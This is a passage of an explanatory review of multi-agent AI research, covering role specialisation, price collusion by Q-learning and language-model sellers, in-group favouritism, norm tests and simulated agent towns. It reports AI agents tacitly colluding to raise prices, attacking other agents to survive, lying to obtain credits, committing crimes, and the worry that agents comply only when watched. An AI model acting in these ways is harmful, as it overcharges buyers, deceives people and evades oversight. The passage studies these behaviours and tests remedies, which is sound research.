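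Small differences at the start of training can determine which agent takes which role. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three reinforcement-learning agents to push a box together. They measured leadership by how strongly each agent's state affected the others' actions. Depending on the networks' random starting values, either one agent led throughout or the lead passed to another agent as the task moved from pushing straight to turning.

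### High scores without cooperation

Mao and Perrault used the same training method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook them, plate the soup and deliver it. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup alone. Training raised the pair's average from 0.2 to 6.8 soups delivered per game, which looks like successful teamwork.

One cook did nearly all the work. It chose to load onions about 69 per cent of the time and also handled every later stage, while its partner chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. The two cooks never passed each other anything.

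The researchers had each cook play alone to test whether the two needed each other. One delivered four soups and the other delivered two. The total of six is close to what they had delivered as a pair, so working together seems to have added little.

In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. Trained pairs delivered 7.6 soups on average. Neither cook could deliver any alone, so the pairs must have been cooperating.

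The solo test shows whether agents depend on each other, but not whether they chose their roles. In the second kitchen, the layout determined who would do what. An agent might also pass the test and still benefit from a partner. Ann and Bob could each make both red and blue items, but they produced more by specialising. Comparing a team's output with the total its members produce separately would detect this gain, provided each member has enough time and materials when working alone.

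### A village in Minecraft

Language models can also take on roles without any training. In Project Sid, which the company Altera published in 2024, 30 language-model agents lived in a village in the video game Minecraft. They started with the same personality and the shared aim of building an efficient village. Each agent regularly set itself new goals, from which the researchers inferred its role. The roles included farmer, miner, guard, engineer and blacksmith, and the agents' actions broadly matched them. Farmers collected seeds, for example, and guards made fences.

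When the researchers then removed the part of the program that let agents form views of one another, roles became more alike and less persistent. This suggests that agents chose roles partly based on what they thought others were doing or wanted. Workers in the response-threshold models, by contrast, react only to how much work needs doing.

The roles are less surprising. Language models are trained on many descriptions of villages with farmers and blacksmiths, so the agents didn't have to invent these occupations. A list of occupations also doesn't show that the village got more done because of them.

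### How to measure specialisation

In 2004, Root Gorelick and colleagues proposed measuring division of labour by how much knowing who is working tells an observer about which task is being done. The calculation uses mutual information:

*I* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* *p*(*i*, *k*) log₂ [*p*(*i*, *k*) / (*p*(*i*)*p*(*k*))]

Here *p*(*i*, *k*) is the share of all work done by agent *i* on task *k*, *p*(*i*) is agent *i*'s share of all work, and *p*(*k*) is task *k*'s share. Suppose Ann and Bob work equal hours at cooking and cleaning. The table shows their score in bits for one day and for many days together.

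| Pattern | One day | Many days |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always cooks and Bob always cleans | 1 | 1 |
| They swap jobs every day | 1 | 0 |
| Each does half of both jobs every day | 0 | 0 |
| Both always cook | 0 | 0 |

A team can therefore divide its work well on each occasion without anyone having a lasting role. If waiting counts as a task, the measure also gives a high score to a pair of cooks in which one works and the other waits, so the solo test is still necessary.

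### Do roles settle?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language-model agents settle into roles. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do, early and firmly. Eighteen agents, mainly running DeepSeek-V3, divided their labour between three goods over 30 rounds. Some belonged to one of two families and the rest to none. The agents discussed plans within communities, which then pooled what their members made and shared it out according to members' preferences.

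A "lock-in" score, with a maximum of 1, measured how far the agents had settled. It levelled off at 0.972 when agents started with equal skills in all three goods, and at 0.985 when each group started with a different speciality. GPT-4o Mini produced similar scores, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 0.833.

The simulation itself rewards specialists. Each round, an agent's skill in a good rises by the share of its labour that it spends on that good. Its output of the good is the labour it spends on it multiplied by log(1 + skill). An agent that starts with a skill of 2 in every good and makes only one of them for 29 rounds reaches a skill of 31 in that good. It then produces about 37 per cent more per round than an agent that has always split its time equally among the goods.

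But the lock-in score doesn't show that agents specialised. Ji and colleagues define it in two ways, both using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. One definition compares an agent's labour with its skills. An agent scores exactly 1 if it spends a third of its time on each good and is equally skilled in all three, so a society of only generalists could exceed the reported 0.972. The other definition compares an agent's skills with what it likes to consume. An agent moves towards 1 by making goods in the proportions it wants to consume, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to division of labour.

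The early levelling-off is also weak evidence of specialisation. Each agent's skills total 6 at the start, and the total grows by 1 per round, so by the end each round adds less than 3 per cent. Any score based on accumulated skills will tend to flatten, even if agents keep changing what they do. Mutual information, or a measure of how concentrated each agent's labour is, would show whether the agents had specialised.

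Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found almost the opposite in experiments with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Teams of agents worked on invented business tasks, such as planning a change to a company's security. In the most successful arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or opted out.

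These teams kept inventing roles. Across the experiments, groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and an index of role stability was near zero. Over ten tasks, sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents made at most 160 role choices and used 115 different names.

Taking turns helped agents avoid doing the same job. In Dochkina's trial with eight GPT-4.1 Mini agents, another language model rated the quality of their work on a scale from 0.25 to 1. They scored 0.72 when they took turns choosing roles, 0.64 when a central coordinator assigned the roles, and 0.50 when they all chose at once, knowing only which roles agents had taken in earlier tasks. Dochkina attributes the lowest score to duplicated roles. Identical agents face this problem whenever they choose simultaneously, as with the dropped phone call, and a fixed order solves it.

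The number of role names probably exaggerates how much the agents' work changed. "Security analyst" and "security reviewer" count as two roles even if the work is the same. If the first agent always planned the work and the last always checked it, but under new names each time, the count would not show this stable division of labour. Dochkina also gives no formula for the stability index. The evidence that agents divide up each task is therefore stronger than the evidence that they never settle into fixed roles.

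### Why practice matters less to a language model

In the classic models, specialists emerge because doing a task makes a worker more sensitive to it or better at it. A language model can write as an accountant in one task and as a lawyer in the next without retraining. If its weights stay fixed and it carries no memory forward, doing one accounting task gives it no advantage in the next.

Roles can still last if something else preserves a difference between agents, as the table shows.

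| Experiment | Lasting difference between agents | Did roles last? |
|---|---|---|
| Johanson and colleagues | Abilities, tastes and weights | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Building skill | Mostly, within a game |
| Mao and Perrault, separate adapters | Weights | Yes, in the run examined |
| Mao and Perrault, shared adapter | None in the weights | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Skills that grow with practice | The score can't tell |
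| Dochkina, skill profiles | Record of skills | Yes |
| Dochkina, free choice of roles | Place in the order | No, judging by role names |

The two rows for Dochkina are the most informative because they come from one research project. In the earlier experiments, which used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini, agents had skill profiles that developed over time, and the system gave each subtask to an agent with suitable skills. The stability index was 0.75 with four agents and 0.91 with 64, compared with close to zero in the later experiments. But the agents in the earlier experiments didn't choose their own work, so the assignment rule may explain the stability as much as the profiles do. A cleaner test would compare the same team on the same tasks with and without a lasting record of skills, changing nothing else.

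Memory and tools could have the same effect as separate weights. An agent that has already read a company's files, or is the only one with access to its accounts, has an advantage the next time similar work comes up. That advantage disappears if agents share their notes and permissions, and they can do this more easily than people can share years of experience.

If agents don't improve with practice, a team benefits from covering all the necessary jobs but not from giving each job to the same agent every time. Fixed roles may still help weaker models. In Dochkina's comparison with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when agents chose their own roles (0.594) than when roles were fixed (0.574). GLM-5's score dropped from 0.574 with fixed roles to 0.519 when agents chose their own.

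## Norms that benefit the agents and harm others

In the kitchen and river games, the agents' choices affected only the players, but in a market, sellers' choices also affect buyers, who have no move in the sellers' game. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high are colluding against buyers, and economists call the collusion *tacit* if the sellers never communicate. Punishment can keep almost any rule stable within a group, even one that harms everyone else.

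Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make, and each of 100 potential customers buys from one of them or from neither. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single period, is 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The table shows the firms' profits, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B charges 1.47 | Firm B charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A charges 1.47** | 22, 22 | 37, 12 |
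| **Firm A charges 1.92** | 12, 37 | 34, 34 |

The firms face the same kind of dilemma as the players in the donation game, except that they cooperate by charging a high price rather than by helping. But when both charge 1.92, only about 73 customers buy instead of 94, and those who buy pay 31 per cent more.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of reinforcement-learning programs set prices in this market. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude. Each chose from 15 prices, and its memory held only the two prices from the previous period.

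The programs used *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each price a program could charge after each possible pair of previous prices. That makes 3,375 estimates, and the program updates one of them per period:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less over time.

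The researchers measured collusion by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π*ᴺ*) / (π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*)

where π is the average profit per firm after learning, π*ᴺ* is the profit at the competitive price and π*ᴹ* is the profit under full collusion. The gain is 0 if firms compete fully and 1 if they do as well as a single owner would. It averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 runs of the main experiment. With three firms it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

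High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until learning had finished and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, this typically happened:

1. One program cuts its price, and its profit rises for that period.
2. In the next period, the other program cuts its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The program that started the price war also charges a low price.
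3. Both then raise their prices gradually, and they are usually back where they started after five to seven periods.

The price cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory, and so couldn't punish a price cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits.

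In runs where both programs settled on one constant price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, although every run used the same settings. Anagnou and Salge see this variation as the arbitrariness typical of norms, since the programs maintain their prices through punishment and different pairs end up with different prices.

### Whether it happens in real markets

Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, or several years even if prices changed every few minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. Further learning then restored much of the lost gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

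Critics also doubt that firms would adopt programs that competitors could exploit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) attribute this objection to several studies, including one by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel. Calvano and colleagues found little to exploit once learning was complete, but left open whether a competitor could exploit a program that was still learning.

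The best-known field evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from German petrol stations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. If the software merely helped each station set better prices, margins should also have risen where only one station used it. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence because good software can raise profits without collusion. Firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use, so it is hard to tell whether real programs have learned to punish price cuts.

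### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need to be trained for each market, so the main practical objection to Q-learning doesn't apply to them. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market in December 2023 and January 2024. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own results, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also an AI.

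The researchers compared two prompts. The cautious one told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the aggressive one encouraged risky experiments and told them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to the maximum with the cautious prompt, while the aggressive prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55 per cent. Whenever the researchers asked, agents with the cautious prompt also said that lower prices increase sales, so the wording probably changed what the agents focused on rather than what they knew.

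Fear of a price war was part of the reason for the high prices. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged 0.04 more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although in theory caring less about future profits should weaken collusion.

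Newer models behave similarly, though not to the same extent. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents with the cautious prompt charged 1.79 on average, for a profit gain of about 43 per cent. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. Those agents charged an average of 1.73 with the cautious prompt but 1.40, below the competitive level, with the aggressive one. *Position* (2026) reports collusion in a small model too, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters.

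Sellers can also collude through division of labour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could supply several products split the market between them, which benefited them because they avoided competing with each other.

### What happens when sellers differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers were copies of the same agent. Fish and colleagues also paired a cautious GPT-4 agent with an aggressive one. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the aggressive agent earned more than the cautious one.

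Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers more widely, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to do so over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' prices than the other | 7% |
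| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger model (32B), one smaller (14B) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has less to lose from a price war, and a seller with little data can't reliably detect price cuts, so neither is a dependable partner. The Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation through its prices. But a difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding a third seller didn't help buyers either, although the agents took longer to coordinate.

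### Why agents favour their own group

Agents can also harm outsiders by helping only one another. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied this with fifteen OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then measured favouritism in separate decisions, as the points agents gave the insider minus those they gave the outsider.

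Earlier studies found strong favouritism based on group names alone, but the agents in those studies lost nothing by giving. When Chen let agents keep points for themselves, the typical effect of the name fell from about 6 points to 2. Past interaction then mattered more. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, favouritism rose by roughly 3.5 to 8 points after a history in which groups had favoured their own members, and it extended to strangers with the same group name.

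To find out what agents were learning from this history, Chen replaced it with invented records. The table shows the resulting favouritism for four models. In the records for the last column, each group had favoured its own members, but this particular insider had been stingy towards the agent and this particular outsider had been generous.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
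|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most models copied whatever they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity towards outsiders much more than favouritism towards insiders. An individual's reputation outweighed group membership in the stronger OpenAI models, but not in the four smallest.

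Whether agents favour their own group can depend heavily on the history they start with. In live games, GPT-6 Astra agents nearly always split the points evenly, so they saw only even splits and kept making them. When the same model was given a record of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group. A designer could therefore discourage favouritism by starting agents with a record of equal treatment, though the same copying would also preserve a bad start. The effect was less robust on smaller models, and rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed it on some of them.

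If two groups of equal size favour their own members equally, neither is worse off on average, but those whom no group favours are harmed. In Chen's experiments, when choosing between an established member of their group and a newcomer, most of the stronger models gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1.

Models may also put people at a disadvantage without belonging to any group. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by a person or a language model. The models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. This suggests that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preference, although there were only a few human judges. Such a preference could penalise people who write without AI, even though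 it isn't a norm, since nobody punishes a model for choosing differently.

### Possible responses and what they might break

Some harmful patterns disappear when the rules of the market change. Anagnou and Salge give the example of high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react first to price changes. A new cable cut the round trip for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Firms can't punish a faster competitor, so no agreement to slow down would last. Eric Budish and colleagues proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders over short intervals and process each batch together, so that being a millisecond faster would rarely matter.

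Garra tested three remedies for collusion between DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, which had charged 1.73 when given the cautious prompt. Warning the agents that a regulator was monitoring the market lowered the average price to 1.58. Deducting damages from their profits, based on how far and how long they had overcharged, lowered the average to 1.51, even though the agents didn't know about the rule. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 lowered the average to 1.33, slightly below the competitive level for that market. Each result comes from only seven runs.

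The results from Keppo and colleagues suggest that variety among sellers also protects buyers, but only if the sellers differ in the right ways. Two firms using models of different sizes could still collude. Variety may be hard to maintain if many firms use the same few models, or even the same ready-made prompts.

Regulators could also test how sellers' programs behave together. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain the programs and run them in a simulated copy of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. They would need to test the programs that actually compete with each other, because coordination broke down at first when trained programs met new partners. As with collective bias, testing one agent alone could miss the problem. Anagnou and Salge propose three checks for a whole group: whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether the pattern disappears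 when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether repeated runs lead to different outcomes.

Assigning liability is harder, because competition law usually targets explicit agreements and these agents make none. A company may not know its agent is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it wouldn't. They quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", which makes companies responsible for understanding their software. *Position* argues that AI agents should need certification before they make market decisions.

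The same measures could also break cooperation that people want. In the fishing simulation, five agents that agree to limit their catches are restricting supply, as a cartel does, but they are also preventing overfishing. Hiding agents' past actions from one another, or mixing agents that can't read each other's signals, would make both kinds of agreement harder to maintain. Garra and Keppo and colleagues tested their measures only on pricing, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

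Damages based on overcharging are less likely to have this effect, because they penalise harm to buyers rather than coordination itself. But Garra could calculate the competitive price from the simulation's demand formula, whereas a regulator would have to estimate it and might penalise a firm whose prices were high only because its costs were high.

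## Which assumptions of the classic models hold for AI agents

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied closely resemble the agents of the classic models. Each learned separately to raise its own profit, remembered the previous prices and lost money in a price war. Language-model agents differ from this description in several ways, and each difference changes the classic models' predictions.

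### Payoffs that matter to the agent

A reward or punishment changes behaviour only if it affects something the agent acts to gain or protect. Reinforcement-learning agents meet this condition because training adjusts them to collect more reward. A language model with fixed weights has only learned to continue text, including text that describes a payoff.

Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a *stake* in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. Stakes that experimenters give a model through the prompt last only as long as the prompt, while emulated stakes come from training and persist across tasks. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has quantified either aim, so a payoff table can't predict which norms would arise among many such agents.

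Some models act as though survival were at stake. In a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, the prompt said only that agents would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33 per cent in GPT-4o and several other models, and under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked other agents at rates above 80 per cent. Anagnou and Salge suspect that the models predict actions that avoid death because it has such bad associations in the training text.

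Fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers reward the responses people prefer, can also make a model act as though it had a stake in pleasing users, even though the rewards stop once the model is in use. Such habits may not fit the agent's situation. A model may go along with a group even when it would face no consequences for refusing, whereas a person who does so may be protecting a reputation. AI agents may therefore ignore a penalty that should deter them, or keep following a rule that they have no incentive to follow.

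### Selection by payoff

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common. But developers and their customers decide which AI models spread. They care about price, speed and general usefulness, and may care little about how well a model does against other agents.

In the earlier donation-game example, everyone had a base fitness of 2, and the helpers' share fell from 50 to 42 per cent in one generation. If other reasons for choosing a model matter enough to raise the base fitness to 200, the share falls only to 49.9 per cent. Selection this weak would take a very long time to remove a losing strategy or spread a winning one. A new release, however, can change behaviour at once. Affonso found that some models cooperated far more or far less than their predecessors.

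Selection is likely to be stronger when customers choose an agent for the payoffs it brings them. A shop that tries several pricing agents will keep the most profitable one, and if that agent profits by colluding, collusion will spread without anyone asking for it.

### Independent individuals

The classic models treat each agent as a separate individual with its own experiments and mistakes. Many AI agents are copies of one model, and copies tend to respond alike to similar text. This helps them in the naming game, where some of Bin Tareaf's populations agreed from their first moves, but hinders them when they have to do different things. When Mao and Perrault's seven agents shared the same trained weights, they mostly either all cleaned or all ate.

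Copies can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that helpers are more likely than refusers to meet another helper, and call the difference between the two probabilities *r*. Helpers then receive *rb* more than refusers on average and give up *c*, so helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the difference *r* has to be more than one third. Copies of a helpful model that deal mainly with one another could easily exceed that. If they meet everyone at random, *r* is zero however many copies there are, and refusing earns more than helping.

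Copies share their mistakes, which can make a convention easier to overturn. In the example of Young's adaptive play, overturning the better convention took five independent mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of all five was 1 in 10 billion. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake at the same time, the probability is 1 in 100. For real copies, it is somewhere in between because they have seen different things, but a single misleading message or faulty update could still overturn a convention that looked secure.

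Copies are also poor at checking one another. When eleven agents are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 if they err independently, but 1 time in 10 if they all make the same errors.

A shared mistake about reputation, though, can do less damage than separate ones. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, cooperation under stern judging collapsed because observers disagreed about who was good. If all observers wrongly think that Ann is bad, they at least agree that refusing to help her was justified. Copies of one model would agree in this way only if they also saw the same evidence.

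### Lasting identity and memory

Tit-for-tat works only if Bob recognises Ann the next time they meet and remembers what she did. Suppose he does both with probability *p*, and otherwise treats her as a newcomer and helps. Refusing saves her *c* and loses her *b* in the next round with probability *wp*, where *w* is the chance of another round, so helping is worthwhile only if *wpb* ≥ *c*. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, Bob has to recognise her at least 37 per cent of the time. Forgetting has the same effect on Ann's incentives as the forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat.

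People recognise each other without effort, but an AI agent's name and memory are files that its operator can erase, edit or copy. An operator can give an agent with a bad record a new name, which is known as the problem of cheap pseudonyms, or give a new agent the history of a trusted one. Updating the model behind a name can also make the agent's record a poor guide to its future behaviour. But agents can keep and share complete logs, which no human group can do. Reciprocity among AI agents therefore depends heavily on whoever runs the accounts and records.

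### Sanctions that cost something

In Axelrod's norms game, punishers lose points too, so some agents leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. An AI agent can write a complaint with almost no effort, which seems to remove this problem, but the complaint may not penalise the offender. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before.

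Punishing one AI agent for breaking a norm may not deter others. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could learn a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. The agents learned from their own violations, but not from watching others break or follow the rules. In a community of a hundred such agents, each might have to be punished before all of them learned a rule that people would pick up from one public example. Training models to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat.

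### Slow change

Evolutionary models usually assume that agents change their behaviour one at a time while the game stays the same. AI agents can interact much faster than people, and an update can change all of them at once.

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a month-long community in California in June 2026, where residents' agents negotiated over which people to introduce to each other. For successful introductions, the agents' negotiation lasted a median of 4.9 seconds, while the median time for both people to say yes was 20 hours.

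At a thousand samples of past behaviour per second, a population of agents would meet a 1-in-10-billion accident about every four months. The long-run outcomes in Young's theory, which human societies may never reach, could then matter within a product's lifetime. But a developer might replace the model before then. A convention recorded in the agents' memories might survive the replacement, while one that depended on the old model's biases could change.

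### Telling a norm from other shared behaviour

Agents that differ from people in all these ways might still have norms. Anagnou and Salge's definition, published in November 2026, doesn't require human psychology. It requires a regularity in a group's behaviour, social maintenance of that regularity, and more than one possible outcome. Social maintenance in turn requires that agents can affect one another, that they have a stake in something, and that they can raise or lower one another's stakes. Each part of the definition comes with a test:

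1. **Regularity.** Check whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group.
2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, and see whether the pattern disappears. If it persists, it may still be a norm that the group once enforced and has since internalised.
3. **More than one outcome.** Run the group again under similar conditions, and see whether it can settle on something else.

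The conformity experiment by Zhu and colleagues fails the second test because the participants whose wrong answers the models copied were only text in the prompt. They couldn't react to the models, so they couldn't maintain the models' behaviour. Anagnou and Salge call the result an *emulated regularity*, a pattern of behaviour that human communities once maintained and the models reproduce without that maintenance. Training to follow instructions sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the conformity came from earlier training on human text. This tendency could still become the basis of a norm if the models joined a real group whose members could penalise dissent.

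In small populations, conventions in the naming game pass all three tests, though they pass the third only weakly because of collective bias. In large populations, the same word can win every time, so the convention fails the third test. This seems too strict, since agents still lose points for using a different word. The third test has more to do with how a pattern came about than with what keeps it in place. Evan Westra and colleagues, whose work on animals Anagnou and Salge build on, require only that a pattern be socially maintained.

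*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't distinguish agents that follow a rule for its own sake from agents that follow it only because they might be caught. Both kinds act alike whenever somebody is checking, and what they do at other times leaves no evidence. Examining a model's internal workings has the same problem if researchers calibrate their tools on observed behaviour.

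Anagnou and Salge don't need this distinction to detect a norm, because they count behaviour that depends on sanctions as normative. Ignoring it could still distort their second test. Agents that don't notice that punishment has stopped will keep complying, and the researcher may conclude that these agents have internalised the rule.

*Norms at a Price* recommends making the most serious violations impossible rather than trusting an agent's disposition to avoid them. For example, a payment system can refuse an unauthorised transfer. But nobody can list every act of manipulation in advance, so some norms will still depend on the agent's judgement.

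### Results that came from the prompt

A simulated society can also show a pattern because the experimenters built it in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, audited 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements: agents have varied profiles, they interact with one another, they remember what happened, prompts control them as little as possible, they do not know what the study is testing, and claims about human behaviour rest on realistic data. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six.

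The auditors gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each experiment was about. The models guessed correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases overall. They did so in 84 per cent of cases for games and social dilemmas, which most resemble the classic models, but in only 25 per cent for open-ended agent societies.

The same six models judged that 50.6 per cent of prompts steered agents towards the result. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 per cent. On a small sample, the models agreed only moderately with human judges, partly because they tended to treat harmless descriptions of an agent's personality as steering.

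The auditors then reran five experiments after correcting their design.

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing it fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Share of groups fitting the theory fell from 61% to 34% |
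| Passing a message down a chain | No instruction to be accurate | Meaning drifted faster, much as it did when agents were told to be inaccurate |
| Following the herd | Agents heard opinions in discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked to one another instead of seeing friend counts | Friendships were still very unevenly distributed |

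*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that reported effects often vanish or reverse. In the first two experiments, the effects shrank by a little under half, and the message chain came closest to a reversal. All five experiments came from papers that had broken at least one of the rules, so they can't show how often results across the field would fail.

The audit is about whether we can learn anything about people from simulations, and it explicitly excludes studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. If pricing agents collude because they recognise a textbook game, their customers still pay more. But a model that recognises the game in an experiment may act differently in a deployment that doesn't resemble the game.

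### Five simulated towns

Models are less likely to guess the purpose of an open-ended simulation, where agents can do many things and have no payoff table. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents, and the roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

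The agents had over 120 tools, a diary, a record of events and notes on their relationships. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software let agents break them. It also carried out any proposal that won 70 per cent of the vote. Agents died if they ran out of energy, which they had to buy with credits. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese report on agent societies, the agents voted every two days on who had contributed most, and the top three received credits.

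The table shows the state of each town after 15 days. The crime count for the Grok town comes from Fortune (2026), the count for the Gemini town from Riethmüller in *Research simulation*, and the count for the GPT town from Huxiu. The last column gives the number of lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed from the town's records.

| Model | Agents alive | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
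| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

Press reports give 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the agent-by-agent count in *Emergence World* adds up to 237.

The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they failed to earn enough credits and, according to Huxiu, all died in less than a week. Even the prospect of death, the largest payoff in the simulation, didn't lead them to do what was needed to survive. They may not have acted as though survival mattered, or they may have failed to work out what to do.

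The Claude town passed 32 new constitutional articles, and 98 per cent of votes were in favour. It also had the most confirmed lies, nearly all from agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none. The town had no crime, but that doesn't show it had a norm against crime. Training may lead Claude agents to avoid theft and arson whatever other agents do, in which case the town showed only an emulated regularity. Removing the agents' power to punish one another would help to test this.

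### How agents changed in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours, an effect they call "normative drift". Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own town, but 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04 per cent.

The Claude figure is three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Huxiu reports that a Claude agent stole twice from the agent that had burned down its home. These were the only thefts by a Claude agent, so retaliation explains them at least as well as drifting standards. The Grok figure comes from three agents. In their own town, Grok agents had responded to violence with violence, and in the mixed town they may have met fewer agents that retaliated.

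Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. A third agent running on the same model committed three, so differences in role and history can matter a great deal even among copies of the same model. Flora and Mira had declared each other romantic partners, and Mira helped Flora with the arson. According to Huxiu, the others eventually proposed expelling both. The motion passed four to one, and Mira cast the deciding vote in favour.

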